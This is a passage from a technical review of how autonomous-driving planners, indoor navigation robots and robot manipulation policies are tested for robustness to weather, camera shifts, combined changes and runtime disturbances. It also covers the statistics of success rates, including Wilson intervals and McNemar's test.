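Many of these tests run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that combines the measures into a driving score. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, write the score for a route $r$ as

$$DS_r = RC_r \times IP_r,$$

where $RC_r$ is the percentage of the route completed and $IP_r$ is an infraction penalty between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning no infractions.

Multiplying route completion by the collision penalty can give a car that gets stuck a higher score than one that finishes. Suppose each collision multiplies the penalty by 0.6. A car that stops for good after 60% of the route and one collision scores 36, while a car that finishes with three collisions scores 21.6. *SimLingo* (2025), which introduces a camera-only planner of the same name, notes that on CARLA's official test routes, planners about as good as SimLingo lose points by driving further.

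Planners can also rank differently on each component. Sahu and colleagues compared SimLingo with their own planner, BF++, on 228 routes through roadworks. SimLingo drove more routes perfectly (38.2% against 33.3%), but BF++ completed more of each route on average (87.1% against 74.1%) and had fewer collisions (47 against 71). *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tests whether planners stop at blocked gaps and continue through passable ones. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score (71.8) but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving planner (0.26).

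Comfort scores can also be misleading. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight planners, the comfort measure of Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short CARLA routes, correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A planner that stopped in fog could therefore appear to give a smoother ride.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test gives the planner camera images from a recorded human drive and compares its planned path with the human's path. The usual measures are the average distance between planned and recorded positions (the L2 error) and the share of plans that would hit something. The car never carries out the plan, so the next image always comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the plan steers a simulated car and so determines its next camera images.

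Small errors can accumulate only in a closed loop. Suppose fog makes the planner misjudge the centre of the lane, so that each step adds a sideways error $b$ of 5 centimetres. Suppose also that the planner corrects a fraction $k$ of any offset it already has. The offset $e$ then develops as

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b,$$

and settles at $b/k$. A planner that corrects half its offset at each step ends up 10 centimetres off centre. One that corrects only a twentieth ends up a metre off, although a car 2 metres wide has just 75 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. An open-loop test would show the same 5-centimetre error for both planners, because every image comes from a car that the human kept in its lane.

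Closed-loop results can vary when the same test is repeated. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with photorealistic scenes, *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that tiny differences in graphics-card computation shift the first plan by a few centimetres. A single episode's score then varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, even on the same model of card. The average over all repeated scenarios changed by only 0.4 points.

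Better open-loop results don't guarantee better driving either. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that open-loop accuracy kept improving with more training data, while closed-loop performance levelled off early. Researchers still use open-loop tests because real recordings can't react to a planner. For this reason, *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, reports closed-loop results only for its simulated part. It also notes that an open-loop test can't reveal a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

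Open-loop tests can at least isolate a change in the images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) applied severe fog, snow and brightness changes to the inputs of six planners, and snow degraded their plans the most. *Drive&Gen* (2025) used generated video to vary the weather and time of day while keeping the traffic the same. The planner was most accurate at noon and slightly less accurate at midnight. With real recordings, lighter traffic at night would have confused the comparison, because it usually makes planning easier.

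### Weather in closed-loop driving

CARLA's original benchmark tested changes in weather and location separately. According to *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2019), it had 50 episodes in a familiar town under two unseen kinds of weather, and 100 in a new town under familiar weather.

The *WZPlanner* tests use a stronger design, in which Sahu and colleagues ran each of their 76 roadwork scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. The table gives average driving scores. LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances.

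| Planner | Sensors for choosing the path | Clear day | Foggy dusk | Stormy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with LiDAR | Camera and LiDAR | 68.7 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| BF++ | Camera | 66.3 | 63.8 | 58.4 |
| SimLingo | Camera | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.3 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 25.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 |

BF++ lost about 8 points on stormy nights, with or without LiDAR, while SimLingo lost almost nothing. TransFuser++ had stable scores, but it did so badly on clear days that this is not evidence of robustness. Unfamiliar weather doesn't obviously explain BF++'s losses, because its training data included heavy rain at night. Fog was not among the weather conditions listed for that data, yet it lowered the scores less.

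The camera version of BF++ uses vision mainly to steer. A separate LiDAR controls its speed and makes it brake for obstacles, so its scores don't depend on vision alone. Each bad-weather condition also changes the lighting, so a lower score could be due to darkness, rain or both.

SimLingo looks much less robust in a second study from the same laboratory. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 scenarios with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. SimLingo hit fixed parts of the scene on 6 of 34 clear-day routes and 16 of 33 stormy-night routes. LEAD, a planner that also has LiDAR and radar, did so on 9 of 34 and 7 of 33. Sahu and colleagues conclude that bad weather impairs camera-only planners more.

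That conclusion is uncertain because the three weather groups add up to 100 routes, which suggests that each scenario ran in only one kind of weather. If so, the stormy-night group may have contained roadworks that were harder for SimLingo. The *WZPlanner* comparison avoids this problem, but it reports an overall driving score for each kind of weather, which could hide a rise in one type of collision. Small groups can also mislead, even with matched scenarios. In one town with 16 scenarios, SimLingo scored 54.4 on clear days and 74.7 on stormy nights.

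### Distractors on the road

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) applied the paired design to objects instead of weather. They built 100 pairs of routes and ran every planner with three random seeds. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic but differed by one deliberate change. To check that the changed routes were solvable, they used a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's internal data.

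Nuisance changes lowered the planners' scores less than behavioural changes did. Irrelevant objects, such as roadworks in another lane or pedestrians standing on the pavement, had the least effect. When an object looked different but still required the car to slow down or stop, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, the four strongest planners lost an average of 7.2% of a score that combines driving score and success rate. They lost 53.6% when they had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

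Distractors may change a planner's behaviour even when they lower its score only slightly. SimLingo kept a high score but drove about 10% more slowly on these routes. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely and unnecessarily around a mailbox on the centre line. It has no cameras and receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain the swerve. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the mailbox resembled the traffic cones that PlanT 2.0 had learned to avoid in CARLA's roadworks.

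### Moved cameras on a car

When a car maker uses the same planner in a van and a small saloon, the cameras sit at different heights and angles. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested such changes in an open loop. They made 3D reconstructions of real drives and rendered test images from new camera positions. The table gives L2 errors in metres.

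| Planner | Original | Pitched by −10° | Raised 1.0 m | Lowered 0.7 m | Moved forward 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' version of World4Drive | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |
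| AD-MLP, no cameras | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

World4Drive was the most accurate camera planner with the cameras in their original position but the worst when they were moved forward, where its collision rate rose from 0.26% to 6.40%. Hashimoto and colleagues' version did almost as badly with the cameras moved forward. VR-Drive, which was trained on images from varied viewpoints, got only slightly worse.

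Hashimoto and colleagues traced most of the failure to the camera positions given to their planner, which uses them to estimate the three-dimensional position of every pixel. The planner had trained with one fixed arrangement of cameras, so the correct new positions produced values unlike any in its training. When the researchers gave it the old positions instead, which were now wrong, the error with the cameras moved forward fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres. Telling a planner where its camera has moved therefore helps only if the planner has learned to use that information.

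The 0.51-metre result should be read with caution. AD-MLP, in the last row of the table, plans only from the car's own motion, yet its L2 error is lower than that of any camera planner. In these recordings the human driver usually continued much as before, so a low error doesn't establish that a planner has correctly interpreted the images from its moved cameras. Closed-loop evidence is more convincing here, and Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2024 CARLA study by Stelzer and colleagues, which found that driving got worse when sensor positions differed between training and testing.

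### Indoor navigation

Indoor navigation tests are usually closed-loop, because a simulated robot can move through a scanned building and see the result of each step. *RobustNav*, a 2021 benchmark by Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, established the practice of testing such robots with damaged images. Its visual changes include low light, motion blur, a cracked lens, spatter and a narrower field of view, and *SpikingNav* (2026) reuses them.

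These tests measure success and also path length, since a robot with poor vision may arrive after wandering through half the building. The standard measure is

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i^*}{\max(L_i, L_i^*)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $L_i$ is the length of the robot's path and $L_i^*$ is the shortest possible length. A robot that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary earns 0.5 for that episode.

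*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven navigation planners under eight kinds of image damage and four kinds of depth-sensor damage. Some of the planners follow written directions, and others search for a named object. VLFM, which combines a map built from depth data with a pretrained model of images and text, kept on average 94% of its normal success rate under image damage. Uni-NaVid and NaVid, which use only colour images, kept 64% and 62% on a set of written directions called RxR. Low light combined with sensor noise was especially harmful to planners of this kind.

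VLFM tolerated damaged images but depended heavily on its depth sensor. Random noise in the depth readings lowered its success from 50% to 0%, and that of L3MVN, another planner with a depth-based map, from 50% to 2%. WMNav, which uses depth only to project what it has recognised in the colour images, fell only from 55% to 49% under the same noise.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two planners on a real robot. Both reached the goal in 25 steps under normal conditions. With low light and noise, Uni-NaVid failed, while ETPNav, which also uses depth, reached the goal in 50 steps. This agrees with the simulations, but one route is not enough to estimate a success rate reliably.

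*NavTrust* doesn't move the cameras, but *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) tested ETPNav with 81 combinations of camera height and angle. ETPNav's success rate had a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points across these combinations, so a success rate measured at one mounting height may be a poor guide to another. Training designed to make the planner less sensitive to viewpoint reduced the standard deviation to 3.7 points.

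### Which perception errors change the plan?

Bad weather may cause a car to miss several objects without changing how it drives, or to miss a single one and crash. Ordinary perception tests count missed objects regardless of where they are. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) proposes judging each perception error by its effect on the planner's choice. It assumes that the planner assigns a utility $U(s,a)$ to every action $a$ in each possible state of the world $s$, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

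Suppose a car can either keep going or brake hard, and its perception system misses a parked car. Hitting something has a utility of −10, braking has −5 and driving on freely has 0.

| Parked car | What the planner perceives | Expected utility of keeping going | Expected utility of braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the route | Parked car | 0 | −5 | Keep going |
| Beside the route | Nothing | 0 | −5 | Keep going |
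| In the lane | Parked car | −10 | −5 | Brake |
| In the lane | Nothing | 0 | −5 | Keep going and collide |

Both errors count equally in a tally of missed objects, but only the second affects the planner. It changes a 5-point preference for braking into a 5-point preference for driving on.

The same reasoning applies when fog only makes the planner less certain. If the planner assigns probability $p$ to a parked car being in the lane, continuing has expected utility $-10p$, so it brakes whenever $p$ is above 0.5. Fog that lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the decision, but a smaller drop from 0.6 to 0.4 causes a collision if the car is there.

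Li and Yang generalise this by treating the difference between the perceived and true probabilities as a vector $\Delta\mu$, and the difference between the utilities of two actions as a vector $\Delta U$. The part of the error that affects the choice between them is the projection

$$\Delta\mu_{\parallel} = \frac{\langle \Delta\mu, \Delta U\rangle}{\lVert \Delta U\rVert^2}\,\Delta U.$$

The rest of the error is perpendicular to $\Delta U$ and does not affect that choice. In one example, a cone stands safely at the edge of the road, but the perception system places it in front of the car. Only a third of the error, measured by squared length, affects the choice, but that is enough to make the car brake unnecessarily.

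Testers could instead measure how much the planned path changes, but Li and Yang argue that this can be misleading. A falsely detected cone may cause a long, harmless detour, while a small error in a real cone's estimated position may cause a small swerve that ends in a collision. Their own method applies to fewer planners, because it requires an explicit utility function. SimLingo and similar planners map images to a path without one, so testers have to judge them by how they drive.

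### When the images are not the problem

A planner can also fail when its perception is perfect. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests five planners that receive no camera images, only a map of the lanes and the recorded positions and movements of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The benchmark therefore does not test the effects of visual changes such as fog or moved cameras.

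Canevaro and colleagues ran planners trained on data from American cities and Singapore in 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. In a separate test, they disturbed the car's acceleration and steering in the original test set, either with independent jitter at every step or with a drift that lasted about half a second. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100, with the strongest disturbances.

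| Planner | Training method | Original test set | New city scenarios | Jitter | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | None (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, with added rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

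The new scenarios lowered every score by more than 20 points, so a planner could pass every image test and still drive badly in Munich. The cause of the drop is less clear, because road layouts, the number of pedestrians and local driving habits all changed at once. Part of the drop also came from having other vehicles replay their recorded movements regardless of what the planner did. When those vehicles could react, PLUTO's score in the new scenarios rose from 36.7 to 63.0.

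Drift did more damage than jitter, even though its typical size was only about half as large with the settings that Canevaro and colleagues used. Jitter's errors are independent, so they partly cancel out, while drift pushes the car the same way for several steps. Planners trained by imitation had the most trouble recovering. A bumped camera could cause the same kind of persistent error through the perception system, and an open-loop test would not show whether the planner could recover from it.

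## What happens when changes are combined or arrive during the task?

Stormy-night driving tests combine darkness with rain, but most robot tests make one change at a time and keep it fixed for the whole episode. In a real room, dim evening light, a crowded table and a bumped camera can occur together, and any of these changes can happen when the robot is halfway through a task.

### Why nobody can test every combination

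Suppose a benchmark has seven classes of change, each with five severity levels. Counting the nominal setting, each class has six settings, which gives

$$6^7 = 279{,}936$$

conditions. At 50 episodes per condition, testing one policy would take about 14 million episodes.

Software testers have the same problem and often settle for pairwise coverage. A set of conditions has pairwise coverage if, for any two classes, every pairing of their settings occurs in at least one condition. With three classes and only two settings each, four of the eight possible conditions are enough:

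| Condition | Lighting | Background | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal | Nominal | Nominal |
| 2 | Nominal | Changed | Changed |
| 3 | Changed | Nominal | Changed |
| 4 | Changed | Changed | Nominal |

With six settings per class, any two classes have 6 × 6 = 36 pairings. Each condition contains only one of them, so pairwise coverage needs at least 36 conditions. For seven classes the minimum is between 37 and 49, a tiny fraction of the 279,936 possible combinations.

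The four conditions in the table never change lighting, background and camera together, so testing them would not reveal a failure that occurs only when all three change. They also never change just one of the three, which makes it hard to trace a low success rate to its cause.

Compact test sets pose a further problem specific to robots. If the set covers seven classes with six settings each, a typical condition changes about six classes at once, so many policies would fail nearly every episode and the results would reveal little about any particular pair. Researchers have therefore mostly changed two classes and left the rest nominal. Testing all 21 pairs at all 25 combinations of severity levels would take 525 conditions, so they usually pool the levels or pick one.

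### Early evidence on pairs

A simple yardstick for combined changes is the product of the shares of successes that each change preserves on its own. If one change preserves 80% of a policy's successes and another preserves 90%, the share preserved under both would be 72% by this yardstick.

Xie and colleagues found smaller losses than that. On their real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% when they also changed the background and 50.0% when they instead added new distractors. In simulation they tested all 21 pairs of seven factors and compared each pair with the more harmful of its two changes:

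$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}.$$

For 16 pairs of factors, the result was between −6% and 6%. The paper concluded that most pairs do not compound and that researchers can study the factors separately.

The real-robot results are too coarse to support this. The nominal rate was 91.7%, and new distractors alone gave 80.6%. If the losses multiplied, texture and distractors together would give 46.4%, and the measured rate was 50.0%. That is a difference of about one trial if each rate comes from 36 trials, as the percentages suggest. The simulated results are stronger evidence, but a band of 6% is also consistent with multiplied losses whenever the milder change alone lowers the rate by only a few per cent.

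Pumacay and colleagues applied all their changes at once, which lowered success by at least 75% of its nominal level. PerAct fell by 28.1 percentage points, from 34.5% to 6.4%. Fourteen independent changes that each removed 11% of successes would cause the same drop, so it need not mean that the changes interact. Training PerAct on scenes with all the changes raised its success by 21.1 points, to about 27.5%. This is still below its nominal level, so the combined scenes may also be harder in themselves.

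### The compositionality gap

*LIBERO-Plus* measures interaction with a quantity that it calls the compositionality gap. Take equal numbers of episodes under neither change, change A only, change B only and both, and keep only the successful ones. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among these successes:

$$\Delta = P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{success}) - P(A \mid \text{success})\,P(B \mid \text{success}).$$

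Suppose the success rates are 0.95 with neither change, 0.60 with A alone, 0.80 with B alone and 0.505 with both. With 1,000 episodes of each kind, there are 950 + 600 + 800 + 505 = 2,855 successes. Both changes are present in 505 of these successes (17.7%), A in 1,105 (38.7%) and B in 1,305 (45.7%). The product of the shares for A and B is also 17.7%, so the gap between that product and the share with both changes is about zero.

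The reason is clearer if the definition is rewritten in terms of the four success rates, where the subscripts show whether A and B are present:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

This is zero exactly when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, meaning that the fractions of nominal successes preserved under each change multiply. Here A preserves 63% and B preserves 84%, so under this rule the two together would preserve about 53% of the nominal success rate of 0.95, or 0.505.

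A negative gap means the combination does more damage than multiplication predicts. If success with both changes were 0.40 instead of 0.505, a shortfall of more than 10 percentage points, the gap would be only −0.013. The success rates are therefore easier to interpret than the gap.

*LIBERO-Plus* tested all 15 pairs of six classes of change on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 episodes for each pair. The table shows the six pairs that don't involve moved targets or a new starting pose for the arm. The predictions assume the policy's nominal success rate of 97.1%.

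| Pair | Each change alone | Predicted if losses multiply | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 85.8%, 82.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Background and viewpoint | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Lighting and viewpoint | 82.1%, 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Image noise and background | 71.5%, 85.8% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Image noise and lighting | 71.5%, 82.1% | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Image noise and viewpoint | 71.5%, 57.3% | 42.2% | 36.7% |

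All 15 pairs came out 3 to 13 points below the prediction, and the gap was statistically significant for 12. Each pair was also 9 to 27 points worse than the more harmful of its changes alone, which contradicts the pattern that Xie and colleagues found. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues trained their policies on varied scenes, and for the real robot they chose pairs of factors that already varied a good deal in the training data. OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, had learned LIBERO's tasks from scenes that looked much the same.

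*LIBERO-Plus* attributes the negative gaps to entangled representations, meaning that the policy's internal features mix the effects of different changes. That is possible, but the gaps can't establish it, because they can arise even when neither change alters the other's effect on any task. Suppose a policy succeeds at every task in the nominal condition, and each of two changes makes it fail at half of them. Multiplication predicts 25% success with both changes. If both affect the same half, success is 50% and the gap is positive. If they affect opposite halves, success is 0% and the gap is negative.

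### Comparing the same episodes

One can separate these cases by running every starting state under each change alone and then under all of them together. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) does this with six kinds of change in simulation. An emergent failure is an episode that succeeds under every change separately but fails under the combination. A compensated success is the reverse: the policy fails under at least one single change but succeeds under all of them together. If $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of starting states that survive every single change and $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate under the combination, then

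$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}} = \text{compensated successes} - \text{emergent failures},$$

with both terms on the right as shares of all starting states. A difference of zero could therefore conceal 15% of each. In the example with opposite halves, no starting state survives both changes separately, so there are no emergent failures and the drop to 0% needs no interaction to explain it.

The method still can't identify which of the six changes caused an emergent failure. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* acknowledges that this would require testing smaller combinations. It also warns that when $S_{\text{conj}}$ is near zero, hardly any emergent failures are possible, so finding few is weak evidence that changes don't interact.

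*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) screens combinations of changes on one reference model, then tests other VLAs on three fixed combinations of two, four and eight changes. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but the selection depends on the reference model's weaknesses, so another policy might fail on a combination that the screening discarded. All three combinations also include noise in the robot's actions, so they don't isolate the effect of changed images.

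### Combined changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 20 combinations of two or three changes on five policies. One combination contains only nuisance changes: a new object colour, a new work-surface texture and a change of lighting during the task. The predictions in the table again assume that the losses from individual changes multiply. Anchor-Align is a policy designed for robustness.

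| Policy | Nominal | Worst of the three changes alone | Predicted for all three | Measured for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.3% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 86.7% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 88.3% | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 86.7% |

Every policy did 5 to 12 points worse than predicted. This agrees with the LIBERO-Plus results for pairs of changes and extends the finding to newer policies, with changes that are almost harmless on their own.

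The combination that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents as its main evidence had a much larger effect but is less convincing. Every policy succeeded at least 69.6% of the time when only the container's opening was tighter, and at least 86.7% when only the object's colour changed. With both changes, success was between 9.2% and 12.9%. The five policies are quite different, yet all scored close to 12.5%, which is equivalent to one of the evaluation's eight tasks. It looks as if one task remained easy while the other seven became nearly impossible for every policy. A new colour shouldn't do that, so a fault in how the combined scenes were built is at least as likely as an interaction inside all five policies. The benchmark's six rounds of human review covered its 1,648 task instances with single changes.

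Some combinations even appear to help. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 38.3% of episodes when a camera moved during the task, but in 81.3% when the scene also had a similar-looking distractor and a new table texture. Neither addition gives the policy any useful information, so the camera movement was probably milder in the combined test. Comparing single and combined changes is only meaningful if each change is the same size in both tests.

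### Changes that arrive during the task

A policy that works in a dim room may still fail if the light goes out while the robot's hand is above a bowl. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* therefore includes 22 types of static change, which are present when the episode begins, and 20 types of runtime change, which start at a particular phase, such as when the robot is approaching, grasping or moving an object. Across 17 policies, runtime changes lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

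The same average for static changes is 32.1 points, but this doesn't mean that a change does less harm when it arrives late, because the static and runtime lists contain different changes. One static change, which alters the robot's timing for the whole episode, left 15 of the 17 policies with a success rate of 5% or less, and it has no equally severe counterpart at runtime.

The results for individual runtime changes are more informative than their average. The table gives success rates over all eight tasks, except in the row for rearranged distractors, which covers seven because the change doesn't apply to one task.

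| Change during the task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Lighting or exposure | 94.2% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Distractors rearranged | 95.3% | 97.4% | 79.8% | 94.1% | 97.4% |
| Target briefly hidden | 95.8% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| One camera drops out | 56.7% | 65.8% | 39.2% | 89.7% | 80.8% |
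| Camera moves | 38.3% | 16.3% | 12.1% | 16.6% | 75.8% |
| Target moves | 5.4% | 50.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 21.7% |

Changing the lighting in the middle of the task caused a drop of at most 3 points. The original lighting and the view of the hidden target both returned after a while, so these rows provide little evidence about permanent changes, such as a lamp failing for good. Among the changes that don't alter the correct motion, camera movement again caused by far the largest drop. The last row is a behavioural change, and changes of this kind account for much of the 26.5-point average.

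### Were the static and runtime camera changes alike?

LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of episodes with a static camera change and 60.8% with a runtime one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats these as a matched pair and concludes that static tests don't fully characterise robustness at runtime. The definitions don't support such a close comparison:

| | Static camera change | Runtime camera change |
|---|---|---|
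| What changes | Position or orientation, or the calibration between cameras | Position only |
| Duration | Whole episode | Starts during the task; a brief shake, a drift or a lasting offset |
| Size | Set separately for each task | Set separately for each task |

The runtime change could be smaller or could end before the robot needs an accurate view, and the policy receives normal images until it starts. Any of these would raise the success rate. The gap between the two changes also varied by suite, which suggests that the details matter. On the Goal suite, LingBot-VA scored 0.0% under both changes, while on the Object suite it scored 5.0% under the static change and 83.3% under the runtime one. Measuring the effect of timing alone would require applying the same lasting offset to the same camera, at the start of some runs and halfway through others.

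A change that affects the required motion can do more harm when it happens during the task. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the plate or other receiving object started in a new place, and in 29.2% when that object moved after the robot had picked up its load. The displacements may differ here too, but the lower success rate makes sense because the robot has to abandon a motion it has already begun.

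### Frozen and live images

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether policies use what they see after a change by comparing runs with live images to runs with frozen ones. In the frozen runs, the policy kept receiving the last image from before the change for one eighth of the task's usual number of inference steps, and then normal updates resumed.

| Policy | No change, live | No change, frozen | Camera moves, live | Camera moves, frozen |
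|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% | 21.3% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 16.3% | 38.8% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 74.4% | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 91.9% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 91.9% | 75.8% | 85.6% |

When the camera moved, four of the five policies did better with their images frozen, evidently because an outdated image from the familiar viewpoint did less harm than a current one from an unfamiliar viewpoint. OpenVLA-OFT was the exception, but freezing its images halved its success even when nothing else changed. Some of the benefit may come from cases where the camera shook briefly and had stopped by the time the images resumed.

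A moved target should produce the opposite result, because only new images show where it is. But live images raised success by at most 9.1 points over frozen ones, and FastWAM did 3.1 points better with frozen ones. The freeze was short, so every policy could see the target's new position afterwards, which may have reduced the measured benefit of live images. Success with live images was still only 5.4% to 50.4%, so seeing the new position was often not enough.

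Giving the policies new images more often didn't solve the problem either. They usually carry out several predicted actions before taking in each one. Across five runtime changes, most of them behavioural, average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out the whole predicted sequence, 24.1% when they carried out half and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

Pausing after the change raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five policies, but the pause itself may not explain the gain. With a pause, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes with a moved target, but in only 73.3% when the target was in a new place from the start. Waiting can't make a policy better at reaching a new position, so the target had probably returned to its old position before the robot continued.

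## How should success rates per class be reported, and how certain are they?

Suppose a planner succeeds in 18 of 20 nominal episodes and in 15 of 20 after someone moves the scene camera. A results table would normally show this drop from 90% to 75% as a 15-point loss for the viewpoint class. Twenty episodes per condition is common in real-robot tests, and Liu and colleagues used that number on their PiPER arms. But with so few episodes, chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

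### The uncertainty of one rate

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If many experimenters repeated the test and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the planner's true success rate. For a rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ episodes, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

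For 18 successes out of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%, and for 15 out of 20 from 53% to 89%.

Smaller tests are even less informative. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials. Nine successes give 60% to 98%, and ten give 72% to 100%. Yang and colleagues use a simpler approximation for RoboLab, which gives about ±19 points for a rate near 90% over ten episodes and so puts the upper end at about 109%. The Wilson interval never goes above 100%, so it suits LIBERO better, where most nominal rates are close to 100%. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks.

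A planner with a perfect score may also still fail sometimes. One that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Twenty successes out of 20 therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure.

### The uncertainty of a drop

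The intervals for the nominal and moved cameras overlap, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether the two rates differ. An interval for the drop itself is more useful. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, compute it with Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. If the rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with intervals from $L_1$ to $U_1$ and from $L_2$ to $U_2$, the drop $d = p_1 - p_2$ lies between

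$$d - \sqrt{(p_1-L_1)^2 + (U_2-p_2)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad d + \sqrt{(U_1-p_1)^2 + (p_2-L_2)^2}.$$

In the example, the interval runs from −9 to 38 points, so moving the camera may have lowered the planner's success rate by as much as 38 points or raised it by as much as 9. With ten times as many episodes and the same two success rates, the interval would run from 8 to 22 points.

Detecting smaller drops takes even more episodes. To have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 90% from one of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 200 episodes in each condition. Measured rates vary more by chance when the true rate is near 50%, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the number at 356 for telling 60% from 70%.

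These calculations show that some results are less certain than their percentages suggest. In the RoboLab camera tests, π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 episodes with the external camera moved and in 12 of 20 with the wrist camera moved. The interval for that 25-point difference runs from −3 to 48 points. The other two policies also did worse with the wrist camera moved than with the external camera moved. Together, the three policies succeeded in 36 of 60 episodes with the external camera moved and in 19 of 60 with the wrist camera moved. The agreement between policies is much better evidence than the result for π0.5 alone.

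### Pairing the episodes

An experimenter can get more out of the same number of episodes by running both conditions from the same starting states. Suppose the 20 pairs in the example came out like this:

| | Success with moved camera | Failure with moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Success in nominal condition** | 14 | 4 |
| **Failure in nominal condition** | 1 | 1 |

The exact paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the five pairs whose outcome changed. If moving the camera made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the probability of at least four losses would be 6/32. Doubling this to allow for either direction gives p = 0.375, so the result could easily have arisen by chance. Even the most favourable pattern with the same totals, three losses and no gains, gives p = 0.25. With no gains, it would take at least six losses to bring p below 0.05.

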